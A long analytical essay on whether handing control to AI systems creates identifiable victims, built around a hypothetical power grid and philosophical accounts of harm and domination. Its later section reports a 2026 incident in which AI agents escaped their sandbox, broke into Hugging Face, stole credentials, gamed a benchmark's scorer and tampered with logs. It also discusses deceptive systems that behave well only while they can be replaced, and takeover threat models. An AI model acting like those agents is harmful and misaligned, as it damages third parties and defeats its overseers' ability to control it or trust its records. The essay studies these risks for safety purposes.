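Derek Parfit's non-identity problem, also from *Reasons and Persons*, is harder. Who is born depends on which people have children together and exactly when they conceive. Parfit asked how many of us could claim we would have been born even if nobody had invented railways and cars. Cheap electricity would have a similar effect in the grid region, as businesses arrive and people take different jobs and meet different partners. Before long, nearly every child there would be someone who wouldn't have existed without the handover.

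Suppose a woman born in year 20 has an income of 85. If the region had kept its engineers, she would never have been born, so she could not have had an income of 100. As long as her life is worth living, the handover didn't make her worse off. The older residents whom it did make worse off gradually die, and after about a century none are left, even if income is still 85. So on the counterfactual account, a permanent loss of control has victims for only about one lifetime.

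Later decisions can harm some people who owe their existence to the handover. A child born in year 10 might be one of them, but she probably doesn't owe her existence to the council's decision to stop replacing engineers, which changed little in people's lives until year 12. She would have existed without that decision, and it leaves her with 85 instead of 100. This argument doesn't cover people conceived well after year 12, who may owe their existence to that decision too.

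Parfit thought that an outcome can be worse without being worse for anyone. If the same number of people will live either way, he argued, it is worse if those who live have a lower quality of life than those who would have lived. This explains why the council should care about year 100, but it does not identify an injured party. Someone filling in an incident form would have a reason to object to the handover but could not name anyone it had injured.

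On the philosopher Elizabeth Harman's account, as Richens and colleagues describe it, causing someone pain, disease, disability or death harms her, whatever her life would otherwise have been like. If the AI system cuts off the heating and a child born in year 20 falls ill, it has harmed her. Richens and colleagues object that stealing half of a lottery winner's prize harms him even though he is still rich. They also think that the word "causes" reintroduces the comparison with what would otherwise have happened. For the grid, the bigger limitation is that living on 85, or on 110 without control, is not like having a disease. On Harman's account, people are therefore harmed mostly in absolute disempowerment, where they struggle to meet basic needs.

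Another reply treats the region as the victim, since it exists with or without the handover, whoever lives there, and its income is 85 instead of 100. This fits Smuha's idea that society can have interests of its own, but a critic may ask why a poorer region matters if none of its residents is worse off than she would have been.

The philosopher James Woodward argued in 1986 that people can have a complaint about an act that left them better off. Suppose an airline refuses to sell a man a ticket because of his race, and the plane crashes. The refusal saved his life, but the airline still wronged him. If the woman born in year 20 has a right to some say over the grid, the handover may have violated that right, even though she owes her existence to it. This reply also applies if income stays at 110, provided that people have such a right.

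### Control as part of well-being

So far, utility has meant income, but both formal definitions allow it to include anything a person cares about. Suppose each resident values the region's ability to take back the grid as much as an income of 12. Without the handover, her income is 100 and her utility is 112. With it, her income is 110, so her utility is 122 through year 7 and 110 from year 8, when the region loses control. From then on, the handover harms her by 2 a year, even if her income never falls.

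If she values that ability at only 8, the comparison is 110 against 108 and she still benefits. So whether the happy version of the grid example has victims depends on how much people value control apart from the protection it gives them against a bad future. There is some evidence that people do value control in this way. In an experiment by the economists Bartling, Fehr and Herz, published in 2014, a large majority of participants valued the right to make a decision beyond any benefit it brought them. But the participants were deciding about their own payoffs in a laboratory, and someone who has never thought about who runs the grid may put no value on being able to take it back.

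### The pets of kind owners

Philosophers in the republican tradition, which goes back to ancient Rome, think that losing control can injure people however they feel about it. Philip Pettit, the best known of them today, defines freedom as the absence of domination. One party dominates another if it can interfere arbitrarily in the other's choices, even if it never does. Interference is arbitrary if nothing forces the party interfering to follow the interests of the people affected, as they themselves judge them. A horse whose rider lets it wander where it likes isn't free, because the rider can pull on the reins at any time.

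*Friendly AI will still be our master* (Sparrow, 2023) applies this to superintelligent AI, meaning AI that greatly exceeds humans in almost everything. In 1970 the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky said of such machines, "If we're lucky, they might decide to keep us as pets." Many researchers have responded by trying to ensure the machines would be kind. Sparrow thinks this doesn't address the problem, because even a well-treated pet depends on its owner's goodwill.

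Sparrow considers several ways in which a friendly AI might leave people free. It might interfere only when this is good for us, but the same is true of a benevolent dictator. It might ask us what we want and then do it. That would be an improvement, but citizens of a free state can also remove a government that stops listening, whereas a superintelligence could presumably defeat any attempt to remove it. Even if its designers could guarantee that it would never want to hurt us, Sparrow argues, we would still be at its mercy if it could hurt us at will. Only an AI that couldn't act against our interests would leave us free, and he doubts that anyone could build one. He concludes that if superintelligence is a real prospect, we have strong reason to stop the research that might lead to it.

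If the grid system is the kind of thing that can dominate people, this view covers the cases that the counterfactual account misses. Until year 7, engineers can overrule the system, so its power over the residents is not arbitrary. From year 8, it could cut off any street and nobody could stop it. Every resident is then a victim because she has lost freedom, whatever happens to her income. She is injured even though another system would have dominated her otherwise. Someone born in year 20 is as dominated as her grandmother, even though she would never have existed without the handover.

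The injury is newer to some people than to others. The woman who was too ill to work and couldn't vote was already at the mercy of the minister and the managers. Pettit allows that domination comes in degrees, so a republican could still say her position is worse if she could once have shamed a manager into helping her and now has nobody to shame.

Gomez's view that losing control is already a psychological harm, as Barrett and colleagues report it, gives similar results for different reasons. If "psychological" means that people experience the harm, it comes too late for the grid region, because in year 8 the council hasn't discovered that it can no longer intervene and nobody is distressed. The residents might also be distressed in year 5 by a false rumour that the engineers have left. If the harm doesn't depend on what anyone feels, the view is closer to Sparrow's, and "psychological"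 seems the wrong word for it.

With Barrett and colleagues' safety method, an engineer can use Gomez's view without settling this question. The method starts by listing the losses to prevent, and it defines a loss as any harm, damage or cost that the system's stakeholders find unacceptable. If the residents find losing control of their grid unacceptable, they can list it alongside blackouts and deaths. The engineer could then treat year 8 as a loss and look for the hazards that lead to it, such as a falling number of qualified staff.

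Gomez's October 2025 post calls for a severity scale for harm from loss of control. If loss of control is itself a harm, the grid region in year 8 would score above zero on the severity axis of *The Loss of Control Playbook*. Everyone in the region would be affected, though perhaps no one very badly.

### Justified domination

Luck (2024), in *Freedom, AI and God*, thinks Sparrow's argument proves too much. If God exists, he could also interfere in our lives whenever he chose, and we could never remove him from power. So if we shouldn't want a friendly superintelligence to exist because it would dominate us, we shouldn't want God to exist either. But many people want God to exist, including some who don't believe he does.

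Luck therefore rejects the assumption that we should want as much freedom as possible. He imagines that future humans, corrupted by luxury, decide to destroy every alien civilisation that might one day threaten them. He prefers an AI that could act against their wishes, and so would stop them, to one that couldn't. He also cites the philosopher Anca Gheaus, who argues that parents can't raise children properly without having some arbitrary power over them. He concludes that we should want to be free, but not so free that nothing can dominate us for the right reasons. He is not confident that a friendly superintelligence would be a suitable master.

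The comparison with parents is weaker than it looks, because children grow up and good parents prepare them to manage without supervision. Residents of the grid region become less able to manage on their own, since they know less about electricity every year. More importantly, Luck accepts that the friendly AI would reduce our freedom and argues only that the loss might be worth it. Luck may be right that some domination is justified, but there would still be an injured party, just as a patient whose life is saved by an amputation still loses her leg.

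### Central banks and expert agencies

If being subject to a power you can't control is an injury, far too many people may count as injured. The Bank of England can raise the mortgage payments of people who never voted for its governor, and a medicines regulator can keep a drug from a dying patient. Luck quotes a later definition of Pettit's, under which a dominator can intentionally interfere "without your permission or control". No borrower controls the Bank of England, so taken literally, this definition implies that the Bank dominates all borrowers and that any government, however democratic, dominates its citizens.

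Republicans avoid this conclusion by asking for a share in control rather than a personal veto. Luck also quotes Arnold and Harris (2017), who call power arbitrary to the extent that no effective rules or procedures give the people under it reliable control over how its holder uses it. The British government sets the Bank of England's inflation target, and Parliament can rewrite the law that gives the Bank its powers. The patient can ask a court to review the regulator's decision. The European Central Bank is harder to defend, because every EU country must agree to change the treaties that contain its mandate. A republican could say, without sounding absurd, that it dominates people somewhat more than the Bank of England does.

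These institutions also depend on skills that people outside them have. If Parliament abolished the Bank of England's independence, plenty of economists could advise a minister on interest rates. The grid region's council has the same legal powers over its grid in year 8 as in year 0, but nobody who could act on its orders. An expert agency would move towards the same position if it relied on an AI system until nobody understood the agency's work.

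The view still implies that much of ordinary life is objectionable. Sparrow points out that many women and employees already live under someone who can interfere with them on a whim. He would welcome this conclusion, and he may be right to. But an incident database that logged every employee with an unpredictable boss would contain hundreds of millions of victims, and the people affected by a failing AI system would be hard to find among them. A record of domination therefore needs a threshold. For example, it could include only cases where the power covers something people can't live without and nobody could take that power back within a year.

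### Consent

Suppose the residents voted for the handover after an honest debate, knowing that the engineers would not be replaced. In *Harm to Others*, Feinberg accepts a version of the old legal maxim that nobody wrongs a person who consents. Those who voted yes with full information would find it hard to complain that the council had wronged them.

Republicans are more suspicious of consent. Someone who freely signs a contract to become a slave is still a slave. Republicans care about whether people can later change their minds. In an example of Pettit's, you give a friend the key to your drinks cabinet and ask him to return it only at 24 hours' notice. He interferes with you when he refuses you a drink tonight, but he doesn't dominate you, because you can have the key back tomorrow. The residents are in this position until year 7, but from year 8 they can no longer take back control.

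Consent also covers fewer people every year. It never covered those who voted no, unless a majority can give away a minority's share of control. Nor did it cover children, who had no vote, or people born after the handover. If the region voted again in year 30, residents could express an opinion about the system but couldn't act on it.

### Power without an agent

Pettit's definition concerns intentional interference, so only an agent can dominate someone. A drought can ruin a farmer without dominating her, and the same seems true of a fall in the world price of wheat, which nobody chose. Sparrow can assume that a superintelligence would be an agent, but the AI system in the grid example might be little more than a program that forecasts demand and opens and closes switches.

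If a person or company can change the program, that person or company dominates the residents. This is probably the most common case today, and an investigator can name who is responsible. Humans are still in control in this case, although the council isn't.

The case is harder if power is spread across many systems and nobody commands them as a whole, as in scenarios of gradual disempowerment. Some republicans think a structure can dominate people. The political theorist Alex Gourevitch argues this about workers who can leave any particular employer but have to work for one. A region that could replace any AI supplier, but could no longer manage without AI, would be in a similar position. Other republicans would reply that the region's residents are more like people living below a volcano, who are in danger but not under anyone's power. This reply fits the common view that loss of control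 is a hazard.

But people living below a volcano never had any control over it. Chin and colleagues describe control as the ability to set goals and reliably achieve them, and the residents had some of that ability until year 8. A woman who loses her sight through illness has lost something valuable, even though the illness is not an agent and she may never need to read again. The residents can likewise say that they lost something valuable when they lost control of their grid, without showing that anyone dominates them. They would still have to explain what that control was worth to a resident who was content with the system and died without ever wanting it to do anything else.

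## Does the harm appear only after correction has become impossible?

According to the fourth premise, the harms of losing control appear only after nobody can restore it. Testing this requires three dates: when people lose control, when they could last restore it (the last correction date), and when the harm becomes visible. The premise holds only if the last correction date comes before the harm becomes visible.

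In the grid example, the harm appears only after correction has become impossible. Humans lose both control and the ability to regain it in year 8, when too few engineers remain, but income doesn't fall from 110 to 85 until year 12. These dates are assumptions, however, and small changes to them reverse the order.

| Version of the grid example | Control passes | Last correction date | Harm visible | Time left to act |
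|---|---|---|---|---|
| As before | Year 8 | Year 8 | Year 12 | None |
| A neighbouring region can lend engineers until year 20 | Year 8 | Year 20 | Year 12 | 8 years |
| The system's aims diverge in year 5 | Year 8, if nobody acts | Year 8 | Year 5 | 3 years |

Correction also takes time. Suppose one engineer in the region can still train others, she retires in year 14, and the training takes three years. If the harm appears in year 12, two years before she retires, the council is already too late, because the training had to start by year 11.

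Suppose instead that income declines slowly, falling by 2.5 a year from year 5. It doesn't drop below 100, the level without the handover, until year 9. On the counterfactual account, nobody is harmed before then, and by then the engineers have gone. But anyone who plots the income figures can see the decline in year 5, and the council can start asking questions without waiting for someone to be harmed.

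So the fourth premise is true if people lose the ability to correct the system before it gives them a reason to. That could differ from one handover to the next.

### The point of no return

The AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo (2020) argues in *The date of AI Takeover is not the day the AI takes over* that people worried about an AI takeover should care less about the day AI systems hold political power than about the point of no return. This is the day when people trying to reduce the risk can no longer reduce it significantly, and it could come years earlier.

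Kokotajlo gives three examples. A company may have contained a superhuman AI, but nobody knows how to make such a system safe, and rivals will soon release their own. Weaker AI systems may have become so profitable that political opposition blocks any attempt to slow them down. Or AI persuasion tools may have made politics so tribal that no government will take the risk seriously.

If profits or propaganda are the obstacle, people could still physically switch the systems off but can't persuade enough others to agree. The grid region could reach this stage before year 8. By year 5, cheap power might have attracted factories that employ a third of the voters. The engineers could still take the grid back, but a council that proposed it would lose the next election. For a campaigner who wants human control restored, the loss of control may already be irreversible.

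This makes the fourth premise easier to satisfy but the date less final, because one long blackout, though it can't bring back a retired engineer, could change voters' minds in a week.

Kokotajlo also allows that influence may fade over several years and may already have begun to fade. In that case, a single last date for correction is a simplification. Each retirement makes taking back the grid a little slower and more expensive, so if harm appears halfway through, people can still restore some of what was lost, but not all of it.

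### Impossible or merely expensive?

In the RAND interview about measuring the erosion of human agency, Benjamin Boudreaux gives three reasons people might not regain control. The AI systems might not choose to hand power back. People might no longer have the skills to take over. And once AI is part of many decision-making structures, removing it would be costly and complex.

An AI could make correction strictly impossible only if it could keep power by resisting the people trying to remove it. A program that forecasts demand and opens switches can't do that.

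Lost skills can usually be recovered, but it takes time and money. The United States needed Fogbank, a classified material, to refurbish nuclear warheads. In 2009 the Government Accountability Office reported that the government had forgotten how to make it, because it had kept few records in the 1980s and almost all the experts had since retired or left. Engineers worked out how to make it again, but this took years and tens of millions of dollars. They could also draw on the country's many chemists. If every region had given up its grid engineers, relearning the work would be much harder.

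Boudreaux's point about removal is explicitly about cost, which could be anywhere from trivial to ruinous. Suppose the council can rebuild its workforce after year 12, but this takes five years and costs each resident 10 a year. A resident lives on 75 a year instead of 85 during the rebuilding, and on 100 afterwards. She has paid 50 in total and now gains 15 a year, so she is ahead within four years of the rebuilding ending. It would be odd to call that loss of control irreversible. If rebuilding cost 600 per resident, she would need 40 years to get her money back. Most older voters would then do better to leave the system alone, so correction might never win a vote even though it would still be possible.

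Correction can also succeed only partly. The OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter on cost-benefit analysis, points out that people who clear a primary forest can still grow a secondary forest, which may look the same but has different ecological features. Likewise, the region might get its grid back but have less skilled engineers than the ones it let go.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines loss of control to include cases where regaining control is "extremely costly". A more defensible fourth premise would be that the harm appears only after correction has come to require more than people can or will give up.

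### Collingridge's dilemma

This version of the premise resembles David Collingridge's argument in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980) that people can easily change a technology while it is new, but don't yet know what harm it will do. By the time they know, the economy has developed around it. But Collingridge described change at that stage as "expensive, difficult and time-consuming" rather than impossible, in a passage quoted in Technology Liberation Front's *The Pacing Problem, the Collingridge Dilemma & Technological Determinism* (2018).

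*Social Control of Technological Risks*, a law review article, compares the dilemma with the decades that followed and concludes that it is real but much less disabling than it sounds. People began to clean up cars only after putting millions of dirty ones on the road, but they succeeded. Regulators had an advantage in such cases because they already understood, when the machines were new, how exhaust fumes and similar pollutants do damage.

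Collingridge considered nuclear power the strongest example of his dilemma, yet the article counts it as a success. Its designers built in several layers of protection, and the few competent organisations that run the plants learn from each other's minor failures. The grid region had similar protection in year 0, when engineers backed up the AI system, but the region then let those engineers retire.

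The article is optimistic about letting controls lag and then catch up, but only if there are no sudden collapses or irreversible changes in nature. It also finds that people manage risks less well when the danger depends heavily on how society responds to a technology, or when the technology's capabilities are diffuse and hard to define. A gradual handover of decisions to AI has both problems, because the danger comes from what caseworkers and councils stop doing, and the same model can sort welfare claims in one town and balance a power grid in another.

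Collingridge thought people could do something about the dilemma. According to Genus and Stirling's *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, writers who cite it often neglect much of his other work, including his advice to keep several technical options open and stop any one technology from becoming entrenched. He also preferred many small units to a few large ones. A region that followed this advice might hand over its grid one district at a time, so the other districts would still have engineers if something went wrong.

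### Decisive and accumulative risk

The order and spacing of the three dates also depend on the kind of catastrophe. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, distinguishes decisive from accumulative risks of human extinction or unrecoverable decline. The standard example of a decisive risk is a superintelligent AI built to make paperclips, which gets rid of the people who might switch it off and turns the world's resources into paperclips. Control, the chance of correction and many lives could all be lost within days, so even a prompt incident report would be of little use.

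In accumulative risk, smaller disruptions build up until a trigger causes collapse. Kasirzadeh illustrates this with a scenario set in 2040. Deepfakes have polluted public debate, criminals use smart fridges and mirrors to break into homes, governments watch everyone, and automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. Then an AI-driven cyberattack takes down power grids on three continents. Markets crash, riots break out, and people who no longer trust any source of information can't organise a response. Regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

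The fourth premise is false in this scenario, because harm appears years before the collapse. The people who lost their jobs or had their identities stolen can be identified, and an incident database could list thousands of them, but as separate cases of fraud, unemployment and surveillance. Nobody reading the entries one by one would learn how close society was to collapse. So the argument's conclusion could still be true without the fourth premise, because a scheme can record plenty of harm in time and still fail to record the loss of control.

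Kasirzadeh considers the objection that past civilisations have collapsed without ending humanity. She replies that today's world is far more tightly connected, citing COVID-19, a local outbreak that disrupted economies and supply chains everywhere. The example is good evidence that a shock can spread quickly, but weak evidence that the damage would be permanent, since most large economies had regained their earlier output within about two years of the pandemic's start.

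She also considers the objection that nobody could track so many interacting disruptions. She proposes that a network of bodies watch different sectors and share what they find, as financial regulators do with systemic risk. They would look for critical thresholds beyond which society can no longer absorb shocks. But she doesn't try to locate those thresholds, and unless they are known, nobody can tell whether the last correction date has passed.

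### Do smaller failures come first?

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect people to notice trouble well before it becomes impossible to correct. In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, they argue that organisations won't give a system important decisions until it has proved reliable in less important ones. If a robot told to fetch paperclips from the shop as quickly as possible ignored traffic laws or tried to steal the paperclips, its owner would, in their view, shut it down and redesign it long before anyone put it in charge of a factory.

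Their best evidence comes from self-driving cars. Waymo was cautious and leads on safety. Cruise was more aggressive, lost its licence and fell behind, and Uber had to sell its self-driving unit. Failures hurt these companies quickly, partly because regulators could threaten to revoke their licences.

Narayanan and Kapoor admit that social media went differently. Investigators can usually work out whether a car was at fault in a crash, but researchers may still be arguing ten years later about whether a recommendation algorithm made teenagers unhappy, and regulators have been slow to act. They also accept that regulators could be too late if companies adopted AI very rapidly for important tasks, though Narayanan and Kapoor had seen no examples of this when they wrote. The welfare office looks more like social media than like a car crash, because its decisions are mostly right and no visible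 accident shows that a caseworker's skills are fading.

*AI Is Not Normal Technology*, a critical response, argues that gradual early effects don't show that AI will behave like earlier technologies. Eight good years in the grid region would not rule out a bad twelfth year.

But even if every failure came early and someone fixed it, the handover might still go ahead. Suppose the welfare office's system gets 50 claims in 1,000 wrong in its first year, and the supplier halves the errors each year by fixing whatever the caseworkers find. By year 5 only about three claims in 1,000 are wrong. A caseworker who must read more than 300 files to find one mistake will probably stop reading, so the successful fixes would lead the office to stop checking. Practitioners likewise told Bollinger and colleagues that oversight weakens as AI agents prove useful.

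It would also be hard to spot from outside. Boudreaux suggests tracking how often people override an AI's recommendations. In this office, the rate would fall both because the system makes fewer mistakes and because the caseworkers have stopped looking for them.

Narayanan and Kapoor could answer that some failures do make people reconsider the handover itself, as several have in aviation. In 2009, the autopilot on Air France Flight 447 disconnected, the pilots mishandled the plane, and it crashed into the Atlantic, killing all 228 people on board. In 2013, the American aviation regulator, which had found an increase in handling errors, encouraged airlines to let pilots fly by hand more often.

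Pilots' loss of skill can be corrected because autopilots sometimes switch off and leave the pilot to cope. People also notice the same day when an AI agent deletes a database. But if the welfare system never goes down, nobody finds out what the caseworkers have forgotten. Occasional outages in the early years might help the office by exposing those gaps while they can still be corrected.

In a later essay, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (Knight First Amendment Institute), Narayanan and Kapoor argue that restrictions based on anticipated harm need a stronger justification than those based on harm that has happened. They prefer to invest in resilience, the capacity to withstand harm and adapt to it. They are writing about misuse of AI, such as cyberattacks, but the same reasoning supports keeping some engineers at the grid. Keeping them there restricts nobody's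 AI system, and it helps whether the system turns against the residents or breaks down. The difficulty is getting governments to pay for it, which Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge is a problem for resilience in general.

### What a way back is worth

The economists Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, and Henry (1974), in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, independently worked out how to value the ability to reverse a decision. Henry's example was a ring road around Paris that would destroy public forests. Planners who replace an uncertain future benefit with its average will make irreversible decisions too often, even if they don't mind taking risks.

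Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, restates the model for a piece of land that someone can preserve or develop. Development is irreversible, and its future benefit depends on something that nobody knows yet. The value of keeping the choice open is

E[max{B₂(0, θ), B₂(1, θ)}] − max{E[B₂(0, θ)], E[B₂(1, θ)]}

where

- B₂(0, θ) is the future benefit if the land is still undeveloped
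- B₂(1, θ) is the future benefit if someone has developed it
- θ is the unknown fact
- E is the average over everything θ might turn out to be.

The first term is the average result for an owner who learns θ before choosing, and the second is the average for one who must choose without knowing it. The first can't be smaller, because an owner who learns θ can still make the choice they would have made without knowing it.

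For the grid, θ is whether the AI system's aims will diverge from the residents' interests. Suppose there is a 10% chance that they will and that income will fall to 85, and a 90% chance that it will stay at 110. If the handover is irreversible, average income is 0.9 × 110 + 0.1 × 85 = 107.5. If the engineers can take over and bring income back to 100, the average is 0.9 × 110 + 0.1 × 100 = 109. Being able to reverse the handover is worth 1.5 a year to each resident. If keeping the engineers on standby costs each resident 1 a year, the average is 108. A council that lets them go to save the money leaves each resident worse off by 0.5 a year on average.

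Residents suffer this loss before year 12. In year 8 each resident still has an income of 110, but her prospects have become worse, much as a homeowner is worse off when her fire insurance lapses, even if the house never burns down. The OECD quotes the economists Dixit and Pindyck, who say that an investor who gives up an option must count the option's lost value as part of the cost of the investment.

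A loss in year 8 would still come too late for a harm scheme, because year 8 is also the last date for correction. But the option loses value earlier, as engineers leave. If by year 6 the remaining staff would have only an 80% chance of taking over successfully, the option is worth 1.2 instead of 1.5. An auditor could record that drop while the region still had time to hire.

However, the calculation depends heavily on its assumptions. The engineers are worth their cost only if the chance of divergence is above 1 in 15, and nobody knows the real chance. If it is 5%, the irreversible handover gives 108.75 and the version with engineers 108.5, so the council should let them go. The engineers also help only if the council notices the divergence and acts on it. At a 10% chance of divergence, they are not worth their cost if the council has less than a two-thirds chance of doing so.

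Keeping an option open has no value of this kind if people learn nothing in the meantime. Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, notes that Arrow and Fisher assumed information would arrive over time whether or not anyone developed the land. Charlier, in *Effet irréversibilité et information endogène*, shows that the case for waiting can disappear if people learn only by making the irreversible commitment, and uses the release of genetically modified organisms as an example. The grid council can mostly avoid this problem because it can watch the system work while the engineers are still on standby.

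It would learn less from a deceptive system that behaved well only while people could replace it, but the engineers would then be worth even more. As long as their presence kept the system behaving well, income would stay at 110, or 109 after paying them, whatever the system's real aims were.

It is harder to say whether a lost option is a harm. If the AI system's aims never diverge, the council will have saved money and the residents will never have needed the engineers. Even without a way back, the residents are on average 7.5 better off than those of a region that never handed over its grid. They have lost something only by comparison with a more careful handover. The 1.5 in year 8 is an estimate of damage that may later appear as lower incomes, so an annotator who added both to the record would exaggerate the harm by counting the same loss twice.

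People seem to value keeping their options open. The OECD describes a survey of 158 people about improving the water in Clear Lake, Iowa. To commit now instead of waiting a year to learn more, they wanted compensation averaging over 75% of what they would pay for the improvement. But a study of forests in Costa Rica found that option value mattered much less to the decision than ordinary questions about what the forests were worth. The same might be true of the grid, in which case the council should worry more about whether the 10% is right than about the formula.

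### The ozone layer

Governments have acted on a delayed harm before. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland argued that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases then common in spray cans and refrigerators, would drift into the stratosphere and destroy ozone, which shields people from ultraviolet light. More ultraviolet light causes more skin cancer across the population, but often decades later, and no doctor can tell which patients would have stayed healthy under a thicker ozone layer.

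The United States banned CFCs in most spray cans in 1978, before anyone had measured a clear loss of ozone. In 1985 British scientists reported that ozone over Antarctica was falling sharply every spring. Two years later, while researchers were still gathering the evidence that CFCs caused this loss, governments signed the Montreal Protocol, which required industrialised countries to halve their use of CFCs by the end of the century. In 1990 and 1992 governments tightened the treaty into a complete phase-out.

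According to a 2022 scientific assessment for the United Nations, ozone is expected to return to its 1980 level by about 2040 over most of the world and by about 2066 over Antarctica. The US Environmental Protection Agency estimates that the Montreal Protocol will prevent more than two million deaths from skin cancer among Americans born between 1890 and 2100. Most of the people the treaty protects had not been born when governments signed it.

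So a harm can appear very late and still be preventable. CFCs stay in the air for decades, but they do break down, and the ozone then recovers naturally. This should have been a difficult case by the standards of *Social Control of Technological Risks*, because the way CFCs do damage was a new discovery. But governments had few firms to regulate, because a few companies made most of the CFCs. Substitutes were available immediately for spray cans and later for refrigerators. Scientists could also measure ozone, so they could raise the alarm without first identifying someone with cancer.

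Regulating AI could be easier in one of these respects, since only a few companies make the most capable models. But finding a substitute is harder, because people hand decisions to AI so that they no longer have to make them. Ozone loss also didn't weaken the governments trying to stop it. Environment ministries had at least as many chemists and inspectors in 1987 as in 1974. But the grid region loses its engineers as the danger grows, so it becomes less able to respond every year. It needs an equivalent of the ozone measurements, such as an annual test of whether its own staff could run the grid for a week.

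## Did recent cases of AI acting without authority have victims?

The grid region is hypothetical, but in 2026 AI agents acted without authority on real organisations' computer systems. Some of those organisations could say what had happened to them and on which day. Their cases count against the argument that loss of control has no injured party until it is irreversible.

### The intrusion at Hugging Face

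Hugging Face runs a website where developers share AI models and datasets. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could find and exploit security flaws, using a set of tasks called ExploitGym. It had reduced the models' safeguards to measure their full abilities. OpenAI meant the agents to work separately and without internet access. They got online anyway, and between 11 and 13 July they broke into part of Hugging Face's systems, looking for answers to the test.

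OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) traces much of this behaviour to tasks that no OpenAI model had solved. These made up 198 of the 898 tasks in the test, but 93% of the tasks the agents discussed on their improvised message board. Most of the agents already had the correct answers through simpler cheating. They carried on because they had read that the test also checked how an agent reached its answer. OpenAI's version had no such check, so the break-in did not improve their scores.

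Hugging Face suffered identifiable harm. According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents ran code on 41 of its production machines and gained full access to at least one. They also took passwords and other credentials, some internal data and four private collections of code. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the company closed the flaws, rebuilt the affected machines, replaced credentials, brought in forensic specialists and went to the police. It found no sign that anyone had tampered with the public models and datasets, but when it published the disclosure on 16 July, it was still checking whether the intruders had reached customers' data.

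Hugging Face discovered the intrusion within days through its own monitoring, but neither it nor OpenAI knew whose agents were responsible. OpenAI's security staff noticed suspicious activity on 19 July, after the agents had turned to OpenAI's own network. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, recounts how OpenAI then asked Hugging Face to revoke some credentials and learned that it had already revoked them, which is how OpenAI found out that its own models had carried out the attack. OpenAI announced its models' role on 21 July.

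Hugging Face was the victim, and it also helped to solve the case. OpenAI might have taken much longer to trace the intrusion if Hugging Face had not been monitoring its own machines. The welfare office has no one in this position, because claimants who receive the right payment on time have no reason to report a problem.

People also regained control. OpenAI stopped the test runs and later updated its first announcement to say it had deactivated and encrypted the research model that did most of the damage (OpenAI, 2026). The incident would almost certainly be a deviation on the scale in *The Loss of Control Playbook*, and Stix and colleagues don't count deviations as loss of control. It fits the European definition better, at least on a literal reading, because OpenAI could not reliably direct its own models for several days.

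### Other people affected

OpenAI was itself a victim. The agents knocked one of its internal servers offline in early July, and by 19 July they had administrator access to one of its research clusters. The AI Incident Database lists OpenAI as the developer, the deployer and one of the harmed parties in the incident. OpenAI would not count as a victim under the taxonomy of Abercrombie and colleagues, which covers only damage to third parties.

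Some victims were less directly connected to the test. The agents took over an application that a customer was running on Modal, a cloud computing company, and used it as a base for later attacks. They also used four accounts on four outside services. OpenAI said the agents only read from two of the accounts, used another to relay traffic, and used the fourth to store data. OpenAI was notifying the services, so some account holders presumably heard about it from the services, if at all.

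The intrusion also did some harm that was spread across many people. Hugging Face advised its users to replace their access tokens and check their accounts for recent activity. That may take each user ten minutes, a loss hardly anyone would report to an incident database.

A German programming site, DseWiki, may be another victim. OECD's *OpenAI AI Agents Orchestrate Unauthorized Takeover of German Wiki* (2026) describes thousands of OpenAI agents taking over the site and posting more than 18,000 messages. It is an AI-generated summary from an OECD monitor that automatically collects and classifies news reports about AI incidents. If the summary is right, the people who ran the site had lost control of it in the ordinary sense, because they could no longer decide what appeared there. The summary dates from September, well after OpenAI's first announcement.

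### Two months without an outside victim

OpenAI began to lose control of its agents long before the break-in at Hugging Face.

| Date (2026) | What happened |
|---|---|
| 12–13 May | Agents in training start leaving each other notes on an internal OpenAI server |
| 26 May | Agents reach the internet without permission, and around this time an OpenAI team sees some of this |
| 27 June | A security alert leads staff to a running test, but the staff on call advise that it need not stop |
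| 4–5 July | The agents' activity takes the server offline, and OpenAI finds that they had gained administrator access to it |
| 7 July | OpenAI resumes its cybersecurity tests after making repairs |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion |
| 19–20 July | OpenAI notices suspicious activity and connects it to Hugging Face |

The AI Incident Database dates the incident to 11 July, which its editors inferred from Hugging Face's account. That was 46 days after agents first got online without permission. CSET's scheme accepts cases with only a reasonable probability of harm, so it could have recorded the unauthorized access in May. But nobody outside OpenAI knew about it, and the managers who dealt with the outage in July did not understand why the message board mattered. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*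 (2026) reports that the company missed several warnings and failed to act on them.

Some outsiders already had a grievance in May. On 26 May, agents found publicly exposed access tokens belonging to Hugging Face users and used them to create a page on the site. OpenAI says it has no evidence that this was connected to the July intrusion. An annotator could in principle identify the tokens' owners, but using someone's account to create a page is such a slight injury that newspapers probably would not have reported it.

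The case is evidence against the fourth premise, that harm appears only after correction has become impossible. Hugging Face was injured while OpenAI could still stop the agents, which it did. The case also bears on the dispute over early warnings. Smaller failures came first, as Narayanan and Kapoor would expect, but OpenAI repaired the server and resumed testing.

Outsiders have checked only part of this history. For METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), two staff members of METR, which evaluates AI systems, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spent a total of six days at OpenAI's offices. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI asked them to look only at 7 to 13 July. The public has to rely mainly on OpenAI's own account of May and June, when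 there was still time to prevent the intrusion.

Greenblatt (2026), the investigator from Redwood, summarised the findings under the same title. About 1,200 agents used the message board in that week. Within four hours, they found a way to cheat on every ExploitGym task. They then spent days trying to make the scoring program accept their cheating, and some tried to tamper with logs.

California's SB 53 would not treat the episode as a loss of control, because nobody died or suffered a physical injury. But the logs may still matter under the law, because an attempt to falsify records might fall under its clause on models that deceive their developer if the episode showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe. OpenAI calls the incident a "warning shot", which suggests that the company might find it hard to deny that higher risk.

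### Anthropic, the UK tests and Medicare

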